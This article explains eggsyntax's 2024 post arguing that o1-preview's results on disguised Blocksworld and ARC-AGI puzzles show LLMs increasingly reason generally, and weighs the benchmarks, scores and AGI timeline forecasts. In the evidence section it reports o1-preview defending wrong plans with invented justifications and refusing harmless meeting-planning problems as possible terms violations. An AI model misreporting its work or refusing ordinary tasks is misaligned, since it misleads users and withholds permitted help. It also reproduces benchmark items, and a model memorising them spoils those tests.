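# eggsyntax's 2024 update, "LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners"

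## What did eggsyntax claim, and what question was the post answering?

*LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) is a short essay on whether large language models can reason about kinds of problems that are new to them. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The AI safety researcher who writes as eggsyntax published the essay on the forum LessWrong on 8 November 2024. It discusses o1-preview, a model OpenAI had released two months earlier. In the essay, eggsyntax wrote that new research on o1-preview should move readers significantly toward thinking LLMs are capable of general reasoning, "and hence of scaling straight to AGI", and should lead them to expect AGI sooner.

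Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as people, and a timeline is an estimate of when it will arrive. Scaling "straight" to AGI means reaching it by enlarging and further training the existing kind of model, without a major new invention.

On their LessWrong profile, eggsyntax describes their work as AI safety and alignment research. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They have said publicly that AI companies are doing their best to build AI much smarter than humans, that nobody yet knows how to do this with less than a 5% risk of existential catastrophe, and that building such systems should be banned until somebody does. These views give eggsyntax little reason to welcome the prospect of such AI arriving soon, so the November post probably doesn't reflect enthusiasm for the technology.

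### The doubt in the June post

The November post revised a longer one from 24 June 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*. A timeline crux is a question whose answer would substantially change one's estimate of when AGI will arrive. The question here was whether LLMs can do general reasoning and, if they can't, whether anything available now or soon would enable them to.

General reasoning, as eggsyntax defined it, is the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, and to apply that thinking in novel situations. They admitted that the definition was neither complete nor uncontroversial, and invited readers to substitute "the reasoning needed to solve the problems described here". Other writers use "system II thinking", "planning" or simply "intelligence" for overlapping ideas, which makes the debate hard to follow and, as eggsyntax found, hard to search for. The definition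 did not require perfection, since people are not fully general reasoners either. Almost nobody can play seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe in their head, though its rules are simple. Generality comes in degrees, and eggsyntax was asking how much of it LLMs have.

In mid-2024 the leading LLMs seemed to have plenty of general reasoning ability. They wrote decent code, handled many mathematical and scientific problems and answered counterfactual questions. Sceptics had also been wrong before. As recently as 2020, some researchers had argued that no pure language model would correctly complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". Yet the same models failed badly at certain planning problems that most people find fairly straightforward, which worried eggsyntax because a system that could really reason should be able to solve them. The models had absorbed "nearly all of human knowledge" from their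 training data, so perhaps their successes elsewhere came mostly from making small changes to remembered solutions rather than from reasoning.

This is a milder suspicion than the "stochastic parrot" view that LLMs do little more than reproduce the statistics of language. eggsyntax thought that view was obviously false, partly because researchers had found evidence that LLMs build internal models of the world. But eggsyntax worried that people who rejected it had overcorrected and now assumed LLMs were fully general reasoners. The June post cites a proof that transformers, the network design behind LLMs, can in principle reason generally when they generate text step by step. The proof doesn't settle whether LLMs do so in practice, because training on text may never bring out that capacity.

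### Aschenbrenner and Chollet

Two well-publicised and opposite views framed the June post. One came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had just released *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on the future of AI. Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and wrote that believing this required only a belief in "straight lines on a graph". He extended three trends. Computing power for training was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again, so "effective compute" grew roughly tenfold a year. The third trend was "unhobbling", the removal of obvious handicaps, for instance by giving a model tools. He compared GPT-2 in 2019 roughly to a preschooler and GPT-4 in 2023 to a smart high-school student. Another jump of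 that size would yield something close to a "drop-in remote worker", and progress would speed up further once AI could do AI research.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that training LLMs on more data made them more skilful but no more intelligent. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he described LLMs as a "big interpolative memory", which stores patterns and can blend them. He distinguished two things that people call reasoning. In the first, a system recognises the type of problem, fetches a stored solution program and runs it with the new values. In the second, no stored program fits, so the system must assemble a new one on the spot from pieces of old ones. He thought LLMs did the first very well, and that more training data gave them more programs to fetch.

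Patel asked Chollet why it should matter that a model can't handle what it hasn't seen, if it has seen practically everything. Chollet answered that the world keeps changing, so no training set can cover everything a system will face. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model met a truly novel task and adapted to it on the fly. Much of the later argument over o1-preview is about whether its results are cases of that kind.

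### From reasoning to timelines

eggsyntax placed the dispute inside a conditional argument. It begins by asking whether the limitation is real or an illusion produced by badly chosen tests. If it is real, the next question is whether scale will remove it, and if scale will not, whether scaffolding can work around it. Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts.

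If the limitation is real and neither remedy works, dangerous AGI requires at least one more significant breakthrough, and nobody can predict the date of a breakthrough from a trend line. eggsyntax joked that it is hard to imagine an AI carrying out a coup if it cannot schedule a meeting with its co-conspirators. If nothing fundamental blocks LLMs from general reasoning, Aschenbrenner's extrapolation becomes "much more plausible", and further scaling might be enough to produce the automated AI researcher.

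The June evidence on scale was mixed. Larger models did better on many of the troublesome tasks. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two AI researchers whom eggsyntax cited, thought the failures were just a matter of reliability. The arithmetic supports this. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 15-step task only about 46% of the time (0.95^15), but at 99% per step it will succeed about 86% of the time. A small gain per step could therefore look as if the model had suddenly learned to plan. However, scaling had barely reduced the failures on disguised puzzles.

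Scaffolding was just as uncertain. An LLM could hand a planning problem to a conventional planning program, or write code and run it. But AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two early attempts to build autonomous agents by wrapping LLMs in such software, had disappointed, and eggsyntax suspected this was because LLMs struggled with planning and novelty. They also worried that describing each request to an outside tool, waiting, and reading the reply might make a model too slow for many uses.

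The step from "one breakthrough away" to "longer timelines" is the weakest in the argument. A commenter on the June post pointed out that a missing ingredient mostly makes timelines more uncertain, because whoever found it might build powerful systems sooner, with less computing power than Aschenbrenner's trend lines assume. eggsyntax's own claim was more modest than a forecast of delay. They told another reader that if a breakthrough of unknown difficulty remains, people cannot naively extrapolate from LLM progress to date.

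### Three kinds of puzzle

Everything then depended on the evidence that LLMs could not reason generally. eggsyntax picked out three examples as the most compelling.

The first was Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle. The solver is given some blocks on a table, some stacked on others, and must list the moves that rearrange them into a target pattern. Only one block can be moved at a time, and a block can't be moved while another is on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The solver has to move C to the table, then put B on C, and finally put A on B. It can't start by putting A on B, because C is on top of A, so it must look ahead. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) used the standard test set of 600 problems, which have three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps.

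Since descriptions of block-stacking are common in books and on the web, the same research group also built an obfuscated version, Mystery Blocksworld. It keeps the logic of each problem but replaces the words with unrelated ones, so that one object may "feast" another. A further version uses random strings of characters. After the swap, a solver that has grasped the rules can still apply them, but it can't rely on familiar phrasing. This is why eggsyntax gave the obfuscated results so much weight, though they objected that the substitutions conflict with ordinary English grammar and that the random strings would be nearly incomprehensible to a person.

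The trip and meeting planning example came from *NATURAL PLAN*, a benchmark by Zheng, Mishra and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024). Its problems are everyday ones in plain English, and the prompt supplies all the facts needed, such as which cities have direct flights between them. In one problem, the model must plan a 14-day route through London, Bucharest and Reykjavik, with a set number of days in each and a friend to meet in Bucharest near the end. In another, a visitor to San Francisco tries to see as many friends as possible, given where each will be and how long the drives take. A third type involves finding the earliest half-hour when two colleagues are both free. The problems are difficult because the solution must satisfy every constraint at once. This was the least reliable of the three examples, and eggsyntax added a warning to the June post after a commenter found errors in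 the problems.

The last was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet published in 2019 and for which he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a million-dollar prize in June 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver works out the rule, applies it to a new grid and has two attempts to produce the right result. In one puzzle, reproduced in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), the rule is to shift every object one cell to the right while leaving its bottom and right edges in place. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a later version of the test. No two puzzles share a rule, and the only background knowledge required is what small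 children have, such as counting and the idea of an object. ARC-AGI is therefore the most direct test of the second half of eggsyntax's definition, which concerns novel situations.

### What was different about o1-preview

An ordinary chatbot in early 2024 started answering at once, word by word. How long it took depended on the answer's length and hardly at all on the question's difficulty. Users had found that adding "think step by step" to a request often improved the result, because the model then wrote out intermediate steps and could build on them. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison suggested seeing o1 as a specialised extension of that trick.

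In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported using large-scale reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to improve o1's "chain of thought", the working it writes before it answers. OpenAI wrote that this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one was failing. The model's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more computation while answering, known as inference-time compute.

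Outsiders could check little of this. OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues could offer only a "best guess" about how o1 worked, which was that OpenAI had added a phase of reinforcement learning on synthetic data and some procedure for choosing among chains of thought when answering. They still thought the change was big enough to need a new name, "large reasoning model" (LRM). They described earlier LLMs as approximate retrievers and said o1 seemed to be an approximate reasoner.

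Whether o1-preview counts as an LLM matters for eggsyntax's claim. If it is a new kind of system, its success could mean that plain LLMs lacked general reasoning and that OpenAI had found what was missing. eggsyntax counted it as an LLM. They granted that comparing it with earlier models was not quite like for like, since it used far more inference-time compute, but replied that the question was whether LLMs could do general reasoning at all, regardless of how much compute it took.

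### From a comment to a post

The update began in the comment section of the June post. A reader called Archimedes pointed eggsyntax to new papers on o1-preview, including one by Valmeekam and colleagues, and asked how far the model changed their view, given that it was much better at Blocksworld. eggsyntax, who had not seen the papers before, answered "Quite substantially." Earlier models' near-total failure on obfuscated Blocksworld had been some of the strongest evidence against LLM generality, and now a team of prominent LLM sceptics was reporting a large improvement. In the reply, eggsyntax raised all five probability estimates from June and wondered whether the research they were about to lead on this question was still worth doing. They then expanded the comment into the November post and added a notice of the change at the top of the old one.

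eggsyntax wrote in the new post's comments that their "only claim" was that o1-preview knocks down the best evidence they knew of that LLMs "can't do general reasoning at all on novel problems". They were replying to a commenter who mentioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which o1-preview scored badly. That score doesn't refute the claim, and it didn't surprise eggsyntax, who expected the model to remain unreliable and to fail at some individual steps of reasoning.

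The post itself goes further. Its summary passes from general reasoning to "scaling straight to AGI" with the single word "hence", and eggsyntax concluded that the new evidence should move "all of us" toward that view and toward relatively short timelines. The June argument supports a shift in this direction but leaves its size open. Write G for "LLMs can do general reasoning". The probability of short timelines is then

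P(short) = P(short | G) × P(G) + P(short | not G) × P(not G).

Results on Blocksworld and ARC-AGI are evidence about P(G). They are much weaker evidence about P(short | G), the chance that AGI comes soon given that LLMs can reason, which also depends on reliability, memory, learning from experience and how long scaling can continue. In an invented example where P(short | not G) is 10% and P(short | G) is 40%, raising P(G) from 50% to 80% raises the probability of short timelines from 25% to 34%. If P(short | G) is 80% instead, the same change in P(G) raises it from 45% to 66%. Two readers could therefore accept everything eggsyntax wrote about o1-preview's reasoning and still disagree about when to expect AGI.

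## How strong was the evidence from o1-preview?

### A disguised puzzle

The results that most changed eggsyntax's view came from problems like one in an appendix to a paper by Valmeekam and colleagues. The prompt describes some objects and four actions, called Attack, Succumb, Feast and Overcome, each with its own conditions. For instance, you can "feast" object b from object c only if b craves c, b has the property "province", and there is "harmony". At the start, b craves c and there is harmony. Objects a, c and d have the property "planet", and a, b and d have "province". The goal is for c to crave b.

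o1-preview answered with a four-step plan, and for each step it listed the facts the action needed and the facts it changed. The appendix also has a key to the vocabulary. "Craves" means "is on top of", "province" means that nothing is on top of the block, "planet" means that it is on the table, and "harmony" means that the hand is empty.

| Step | o1-preview's plan | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feast object b from object c | Lift block B off block C |
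| 2 | Succumb object b | Put block B on the table |
| 3 | Attack object c | Pick up block C |
| 4 | Overcome object c from object b | Put block C on block B |

In plain English, B sits on C and the solver has to swap them. In the disguised version, the solver has to work from the stated rules and keep track of what is true after each action. The gap between a model's scores on the two versions therefore indicates how much it relies on familiar wording.

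eggsyntax had complained that the strange vocabulary made the test needlessly hard. An experiment with GPT-4 suggests that vocabulary was not the main obstacle. Valmeekam and colleagues put the full key in the prompt and invited the model to translate the problem into blocks, solve it and translate the answer back. LLMs are good at translation, and GPT-4 solved about 34% of the plain problems, yet with the key it solved only 10% of the disguised ones.

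### The scores

The group had been giving new models the same 600 small Blocksworld problems since 2022, as part of a test suite called PlanBench. The table compares o1-preview with the best of the ten earlier models. "No example" (zero-shot) means the prompt contained only the problem, and "one example" (one-shot) means it also contained a solved problem.

| Version | o1-preview, no example | Best earlier model, no example | Best earlier model, one example |
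|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.8% | 62.6% (LLaMA 3.1 405B) | 57.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Mystery | 52.8% | 0.8% (LLaMA 3.1 405B) | 4.3% (GPT-4) |
| Random strings | 37.3% | 0% | not reported |

*LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* gives 57.6% as the best previous result on plain Blocksworld, but that was the best score with one example. o1-preview was given no example, so its score should be compared with the best previous score without one, 62.6%. The improvement was therefore 35 percentage points rather than 40. This mistake doesn't affect the argument much, because eggsyntax based it on the disguised problems and quoted those figures correctly.

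The jump from 0.8% to 52.8% is hard to dismiss, because a system that could only retrieve and adapt familiar plans should have stayed near zero, as every earlier model had. But o1-preview still lost 45 points when the words changed, and a solver working purely from the rules would have lost none. It also did worse on the Mystery problems when the prompt included a solved example (41.6%), which is odd for a system that has grasped the rules. The scores fit a model that can sometimes reason from unfamiliar rules but still gets a lot of help from familiar language.

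### What the post left out

The same paper reports several weaker results that eggsyntax didn't mention. o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest solutions of 20 to 40 steps, even though these were stated in plain form. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

A fixed chance of error at each step can't explain a fall that steep. Even if all 600 of the small problems took just two steps, the most pessimistic assumption, a 97.8% success rate would mean getting about 98.9% of steps right, and a 40-step plan would still succeed 64% of the time (0.978^20). So o1-preview must have made more errors per step as the problems grew. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that this early version seemed to have an artificial cap on how much reasoning it could write, which may have been part of the cause. The larger problems also came in a formal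 planning notation instead of English.

The researchers then altered 100 small problems to make the goal impossible. o1-preview correctly identified 27% of them as impossible. For 54% it produced a complete plan, which was necessarily wrong, and for the rest it returned an empty plan without explanation. It sometimes defended its mistakes inventively, in one case arguing that a goal counted as achieved because it had been true at some point during the plan. When random strings replaced the words in the problems, it recognised 16% of impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable ones impossible. Even this was a change from earlier models, which almost never called any problem impossible.

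o1-preview was also expensive to run, at about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on a plain problem and 83 on a Mystery one. Fast Downward is the better choice for someone who only wants to stack blocks, but it can only solve planning problems that somebody has already written in its notation, so its advantage has little bearing on eggsyntax's question.

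The failures on larger and impossible problems matter more, because eggsyntax's definition of general reasoning requires care and precision. But these failures don't restore the June argument, which depended on models failing almost completely at disguised problems.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that appeared a month before eggsyntax's post, both strengthened and weakened the evidence. It paired o1-preview with a program that checked each plan and sent back the errors. On the 110 larger problems, the success rate rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds. This supports eggsyntax's suggestion that scaffolding could work around a model's weaknesses, at least where a program can check the answer. o1-preview also solved 94% of 200 problems about delivering packages, and 52% when random strings replaced the words, so its success wasn't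 limited to Blocksworld. But it solved only 12.7% of 55 problems from Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a grid, where a bad push can make the goal unreachable.

### Had the model seen the problems before?

A commenter on eggsyntax's post worried about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or close copies of them, because Blocksworld and ARC-AGI had been on the internet for years. The commenter suggested that o1 might still be matching patterns and have more relevant patterns to match, but doubted that this could explain the whole improvement.

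Valmeekam and colleagues created the random-string test to address this worry. The words of Mystery Blocksworld were public, so they generated new random names and wrote a new prompt. eggsyntax replied to the commenter that o1-preview's accuracy had dipped by 30% but was still 50 times that of the best previous model. The score fell from 52.8% to 37.3%, a drop of 15.5 percentage points, or 29% of the original score. The ratio is closer to 45, and it compares o1-preview's 224 correct answers on random strings with LLaMA's 5 on the older Mystery version. The earlier models scored zero on random strings, so no ratio can be calculated for that test.

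The 15.5-point fall probably isn't a clean measure of contamination, because random strings are also harder to read and keep apart. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) isolated the effect of names by gradually replacing the terms in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without o1's kind of training, fell from 67.5% to 40%. With only 40 problems those figures are rough, but they show that unfamiliar names alone can greatly reduce accuracy. They also show that a conventional LLM can solve some disguised problems if they are easy enough. The larger set from which these 40 came had a median solution of only four steps.

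Contamination can't explain the main result, because the answers to freshly disguised problems couldn't have been in o1's training data. But the test can't rule out that OpenAI trained o1 on many planning problems of the same general type, and that the model learned a method that carries over to new names. Chollet and eggsyntax disagree about whether to call that reasoning or a more abstract kind of recall.

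### More computation, and a new name

eggsyntax conceded in a footnote that o1-preview had used far more inference-time compute than the models it beat, so its score may partly reflect a bigger budget. The ARC-AGI puzzles show how much a budget can do. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 small programs for each puzzle and tested them against the puzzle's examples. This method scored 43%, about twice what o1-preview later achieved by itself.

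eggsyntax's answer, that the question was whether LLMs can reason at all, is reasonable for Blocksworld. No outside program told o1-preview which of its attempts were valid, so it had to use the extra computation to find and check a plan by itself. The objection has more force against the conclusion about timelines, because an ability that costs 23 times as much as GPT-4 is less useful than one that comes free with scale.

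The most heated disagreement was over what to call o1. Valmeekam and colleagues kept "LLMs still can't plan" in their title and put o1 in a new category, the large reasoning model. In another footnote, eggsyntax said it was hard to refrain from "jumping up and down and yelling about the level of goalpost-moving".

The researchers could justify the new category by their own guess about how o1 worked and by OpenAI's announcement that it was starting a new series and "resetting the counter back to 1". They also had reason to start measuring cost, because the amount of reasoning o1 does varies from problem to problem and OpenAI charges the user for it. To explain the harder tests, they wrote that they had designed PlanBench from the start as a set of tools for generating new problems, and that a fixed set of 600 could only give an upper limit on ability.

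eggsyntax's complaint is still partly fair. The group's long-standing claim was that LLMs work by approximate retrieval and so can't plan. If any model that starts to plan thereby stops being an LLM, no result can count against the claim. And the group's own best guess was that o1 consisted of a modified GPT-4o with further training on top.

Whether o1 counts as an LLM matters less for timelines than either side implies. The June post warned that AGI might be at least one breakthrough away. If o1 is an LLM, the evidence for that warning was weaker than it seemed. If o1 is something new, such a breakthrough had already happened by September 2024. Both readings favour shorter timelines, although the second leaves open how many more breakthroughs are needed.

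### The weaker evidence

eggsyntax also cited ARC-AGI, where the case is much thinner. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from the organisation that runs the competition, gives scores on two sets of puzzles. One set is public, and the organisation withholds the other from publication.

| Model | Public puzzles | Unpublished puzzles | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 0.3 |
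| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 0.3 |
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% | 4.2 |

The post compares o1-preview with GPT-4o, whose score it more than doubled. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not have o1's training, did as well on the public puzzles in less than a tenth of the time. ARC-AGI therefore gave little reason in 2024 to think o1's method was special, though it did show that LLMs in general were improving. eggsyntax mentioned Sonnet's score but did not draw this conclusion. eggsyntax also told the commenter that contamination was impossible to judge here, because nobody had tested o1-preview on the fully private puzzles. However, the unpublished set gives some indication. o1-preview scored only 3 points lower on it than on the public puzzles, while Sonnet scored 7 points lower, so there is no sign that o1-preview depended more than Sonnet on having seen the public puzzles.

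ARC Prize interpreted o1 as a move from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning": o1 had learned many reusable patterns of reasoning and would struggle where it had to invent a new one. The 2024 scores fit that interpretation fairly well. Blocksworld has one small set of rules, even when they are renamed, and o1-preview did far better on it than earlier models. Every ARC-AGI puzzle has a different rule, and o1-preview barely beat Sonnet on those. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* later reported that a preview of OpenAI's next model, o3, had reached 75.7% on ARC-AGI, which made the interpretation look less secure.

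The trip and meeting planning evidence had more serious flaws. In a comment on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a reader pointed out a meeting problem whose official solution has the visitor travel between two San Francisco neighbourhoods in 10 minutes, though the prompt never gives that travel time. The same solution leaves out one of the friends the visitor had to meet. The 14-day trip through Bucharest, London and Reykjavik requires stays of 5, 4 and 7 days, which add up to 16. They fit into 14 days only if each of the two flight days counts towards both cities, which few travellers would guess. The reader added that if days can count twice, Zheng and colleagues' claim that each trip has only one solution also looks doubtful.

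Bad test problems weaken the June case against LLMs, as eggsyntax said, but they aren't evidence in their favour. The available evidence was unfavourable. In Valmeekam and colleagues' follow-up, o1-preview solved 4% of the ten-city trip problems, fewer than Gemini 1.5 Pro had. It refused to attempt the meeting problems and flagged them as possible violations of OpenAI's terms.

Instead of this benchmark, eggsyntax cited a wider study of planning. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and o1-preview on about ten problems in each of six tasks.

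| Task | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 100% |
| Grippers (robots carry balls between rooms) | 70% | 90% |
| Tyreworld (changing flat tyres) | 10% | 100% |
| Barman (a robot mixes drinks) | 0% | 0% |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor without trapping themselves) | 0% | 0% |
| Termes (a robot builds structures from blocks) | 0% | 0% |

eggsyntax described these results as "substantial improvements", which is true of two tasks and arguably of a third. On the other three, o1-preview solved nothing. It did fail differently on Floortile, where GPT-4 broke the rules in nine cases and o1-preview in only three. In the other seven it mostly respected the rules but couldn't find a workable plan. With so few problems, all of these percentages are loose. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and ten failures with one as high as 31%.

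Wang and colleagues also replaced the names in Tyreworld with random symbols, and o1-preview's score dropped from 100% to 20%, a much larger fall than on Blocksworld. This suggests that the original score relied heavily on common knowledge about changing tyres, such as loosening the nuts before jacking up the car. This result was the strongest evidence for the sceptical view available in November 2024.

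### Planning since 2024

Tests of later models have resolved several of these doubts. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on 360 new problems they wrote in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks and need more than a thousand steps. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a separate program checked the plans. They have since revised the paper to include newer models.

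Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems. The best conventional planner, given half an hour per problem, solved 234. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231. The ability is recent. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with the original names and none with random ones. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained specifically for reasoning, solved 205 with the original names and 152 with random ones. Gemini did much better than the planners at making sandwiches for children with allergies (44 to 23) but much worse at directing planetary rovers (16 to 31). The planners also needed only one processor core and a small amount of memory.

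Google's models show their reasoning, so Corrêa and colleagues could check it for signs of recall. They found that Gemini regularly recognised four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone. It could then use what it had learned about those puzzles in training. But the published scores show that disguising the domains lowered Gemini's score by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. If its success depended on recognition, its score should have fallen much more in the second group. Gemini's written reasoning may not reveal every kind of recognition, but this is better evidence against mere recall than anything available for o1-preview.

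Not every recent model does so well. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 50 problems from the old Mystery Blocksworld set. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97%, but GPT-5.4 scored only 33%, below o1-preview's score two years earlier. The researchers used another LLM to grade the answers and warned that such grading is fragile, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

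Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They asked open models 1,040 questions about planning problems and used a statistical method from educational testing to infer the abilities behind the answers. Two abilities fitted the data best. The first, working out which actions are possible now and what each would change, improved strongly with model size and with longer reasoning. The second, which they call "structural enumeration", is working out which situations can ever be reached and which facts must be true at some point in any successful plan. It hardly improved with either. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of success on each ability, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other.

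The models did better when given a complete list of reachable situations. On one type of question, the list raised the score of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 57% to 70%. When the same model had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35%, mostly because it described the problem to the program incorrectly.

Huang and colleagues tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial systems, and they acknowledge that larger models might behave differently. Their result therefore can't overturn what Corrêa and colleagues found with Gemini. The two studies also measured different things. A model can show that a goal is reachable by finding one plan that works, but to show that a goal is unreachable it has to rule out every plan. o1-preview did badly at this in 2024, recognising 27% of the impossible problems. Corrêa and colleagues counted only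 valid plans, so Gemini's 245 successes do not show whether it would recognise an impossible problem.

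## What did the update imply for timelines, and how did the forecasts turn out?

### From a weaker barrier to a shorter timeline

eggsyntax's conclusion takes three steps. New results had weakened the evidence that something blocks LLMs from general reasoning. LLMs are therefore more likely to scale straight to AGI, and so AGI should arrive sooner. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* gives no date for AGI, either before or after the update.

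The middle step needs the most care, because losing evidence for a barrier is different from gaining evidence against one. As a made-up example, suppose someone is 30% confident that LLMs face a barrier, and LLMs' failures on disguised puzzles raise this to 50%. If the puzzles turn out to be faulty, as the trip-planning ones did, the failures mean little and the person should return to about 30%. Going lower requires a result that would be surprising if the barrier existed, such as o1-preview's success on disguised Blocksworld. If such a success is three times as likely without a barrier as with one, it lowers the person's confidence from 50% to 25%.

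But this calculation concerns only a barrier to solving unfamiliar puzzles. Limits on reliability or on learning from experience could delay AGI just as much.

### Five forecasts

eggsyntax ended the post by revising five probabilities from June. Three of them concern a score of 85% on ARC-AGI, the mark that the competition's organisers had set for the grand prize. A "hybrid" system here is one like Ryan Greenblatt's, which combines an LLM with ordinary software.

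| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs keep improving on Blocksworld and ARC-AGI as they scale | 75% | 100% | Happened, if "scale" includes o1's kind of training |
| LLMs on their own reach 85% on ARC-AGI before hybrids do | 10% | 20% | Probably happened, within six weeks |
| The GPT-5 and Claude 4 generation, with tools, reaches 85% | 60% | 75% | Happened |
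| The GPT-6 and Claude 5 generation, with tools, reaches 85% | 75% | 90% | Happened |
| The current architecture, with scaffolding and tools, does original AI research | 65% | 80% | Probably happened, though the evidence is indirect |

In footnotes to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax admitted that two of these forecasts were hard to define precisely. Whether the GPT-5 generation reaches 85% depends partly on how much computation is used for each puzzle, so they proposed a limit of 10,000 calls to the model. They thought the forecast about AI research wasn't "really operationalizable at all", would not bet on either side of it at 65%, and said readers could treat it as "bullshit".

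None of the forecasts has a calendar deadline, so although they can show whether LLMs ran into a barrier, they provide little evidence about when AGI will come. They also overlap so much that any system that did well on ARC-AGI would help to settle four of them, which makes five successes weaker evidence than they seem.

eggsyntax raised the first forecast to 100% because "this is now a thing that has happened". That depends on what counts as scale. In June, eggsyntax had pointed out that Aschenbrenner's main graph showed only the growth of base models, meaning larger networks trained on more text. o1-preview's gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The June post had even set aside improvements from such further training as "too vague to really evaluate", and they turned out to be what mattered. Base models had been getting better at plain Blocksworld and at ARC-AGI,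 but they had made almost no progress on the disguised problems. A figure of 90% or 95% would have been easier to defend at the time. Still, o1's method gave companies something new to scale.

### Who reached 85% first?

The answer depends on which ARC-AGI puzzles one counts. Anyone can download the public puzzles, but the prize depends on a private set that competitors' programs must solve offline. Commercial models such as GPT-4o run on their makers' computers, so testing them on the private set would have meant sending the companies the puzzles. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that the organisers therefore created a "semi-private" set for those models.

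On 20 December 2024, six weeks after eggsyntax's post, ARC Prize published results for a preview of OpenAI's o3, which it had tested at two levels of compute.

| Test set | Puzzles | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 400 | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Semi-private | 100 | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Private (for the prize) | 100 | not tested | not tested |

The best earlier result was 53%, from a hybrid that the researcher Jeremy Berman built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a code interpreter and a procedure modelled on evolution. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that figure and gives 32% as the highest score for o1 and o1-preview. Most of eggsyntax's increase from 10% to 20% came from the possibility that the full o1 was already close to 85%. The full o1 was not that close, but its successor scored above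 85%. In the prize competition, where entrants had far less computing power, the top score that year was 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). So an LLM apparently reached 85% before the hybrids did, which eggsyntax had called "quite unlikely".

Three things make that verdict less certain. The 87.5% run cost about $456,000 by ARC Prize's later estimate, or $4,560 per puzzle, while people will solve the puzzles for about $5 each. o3 scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's total limit of $10,000. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training and have different rules from the test puzzles, but ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped. Finally, in the 87.5% run o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and somehow chose among them, which makes it fairly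 similar to Greenblatt's system. ARC Prize guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought while another model judged them.

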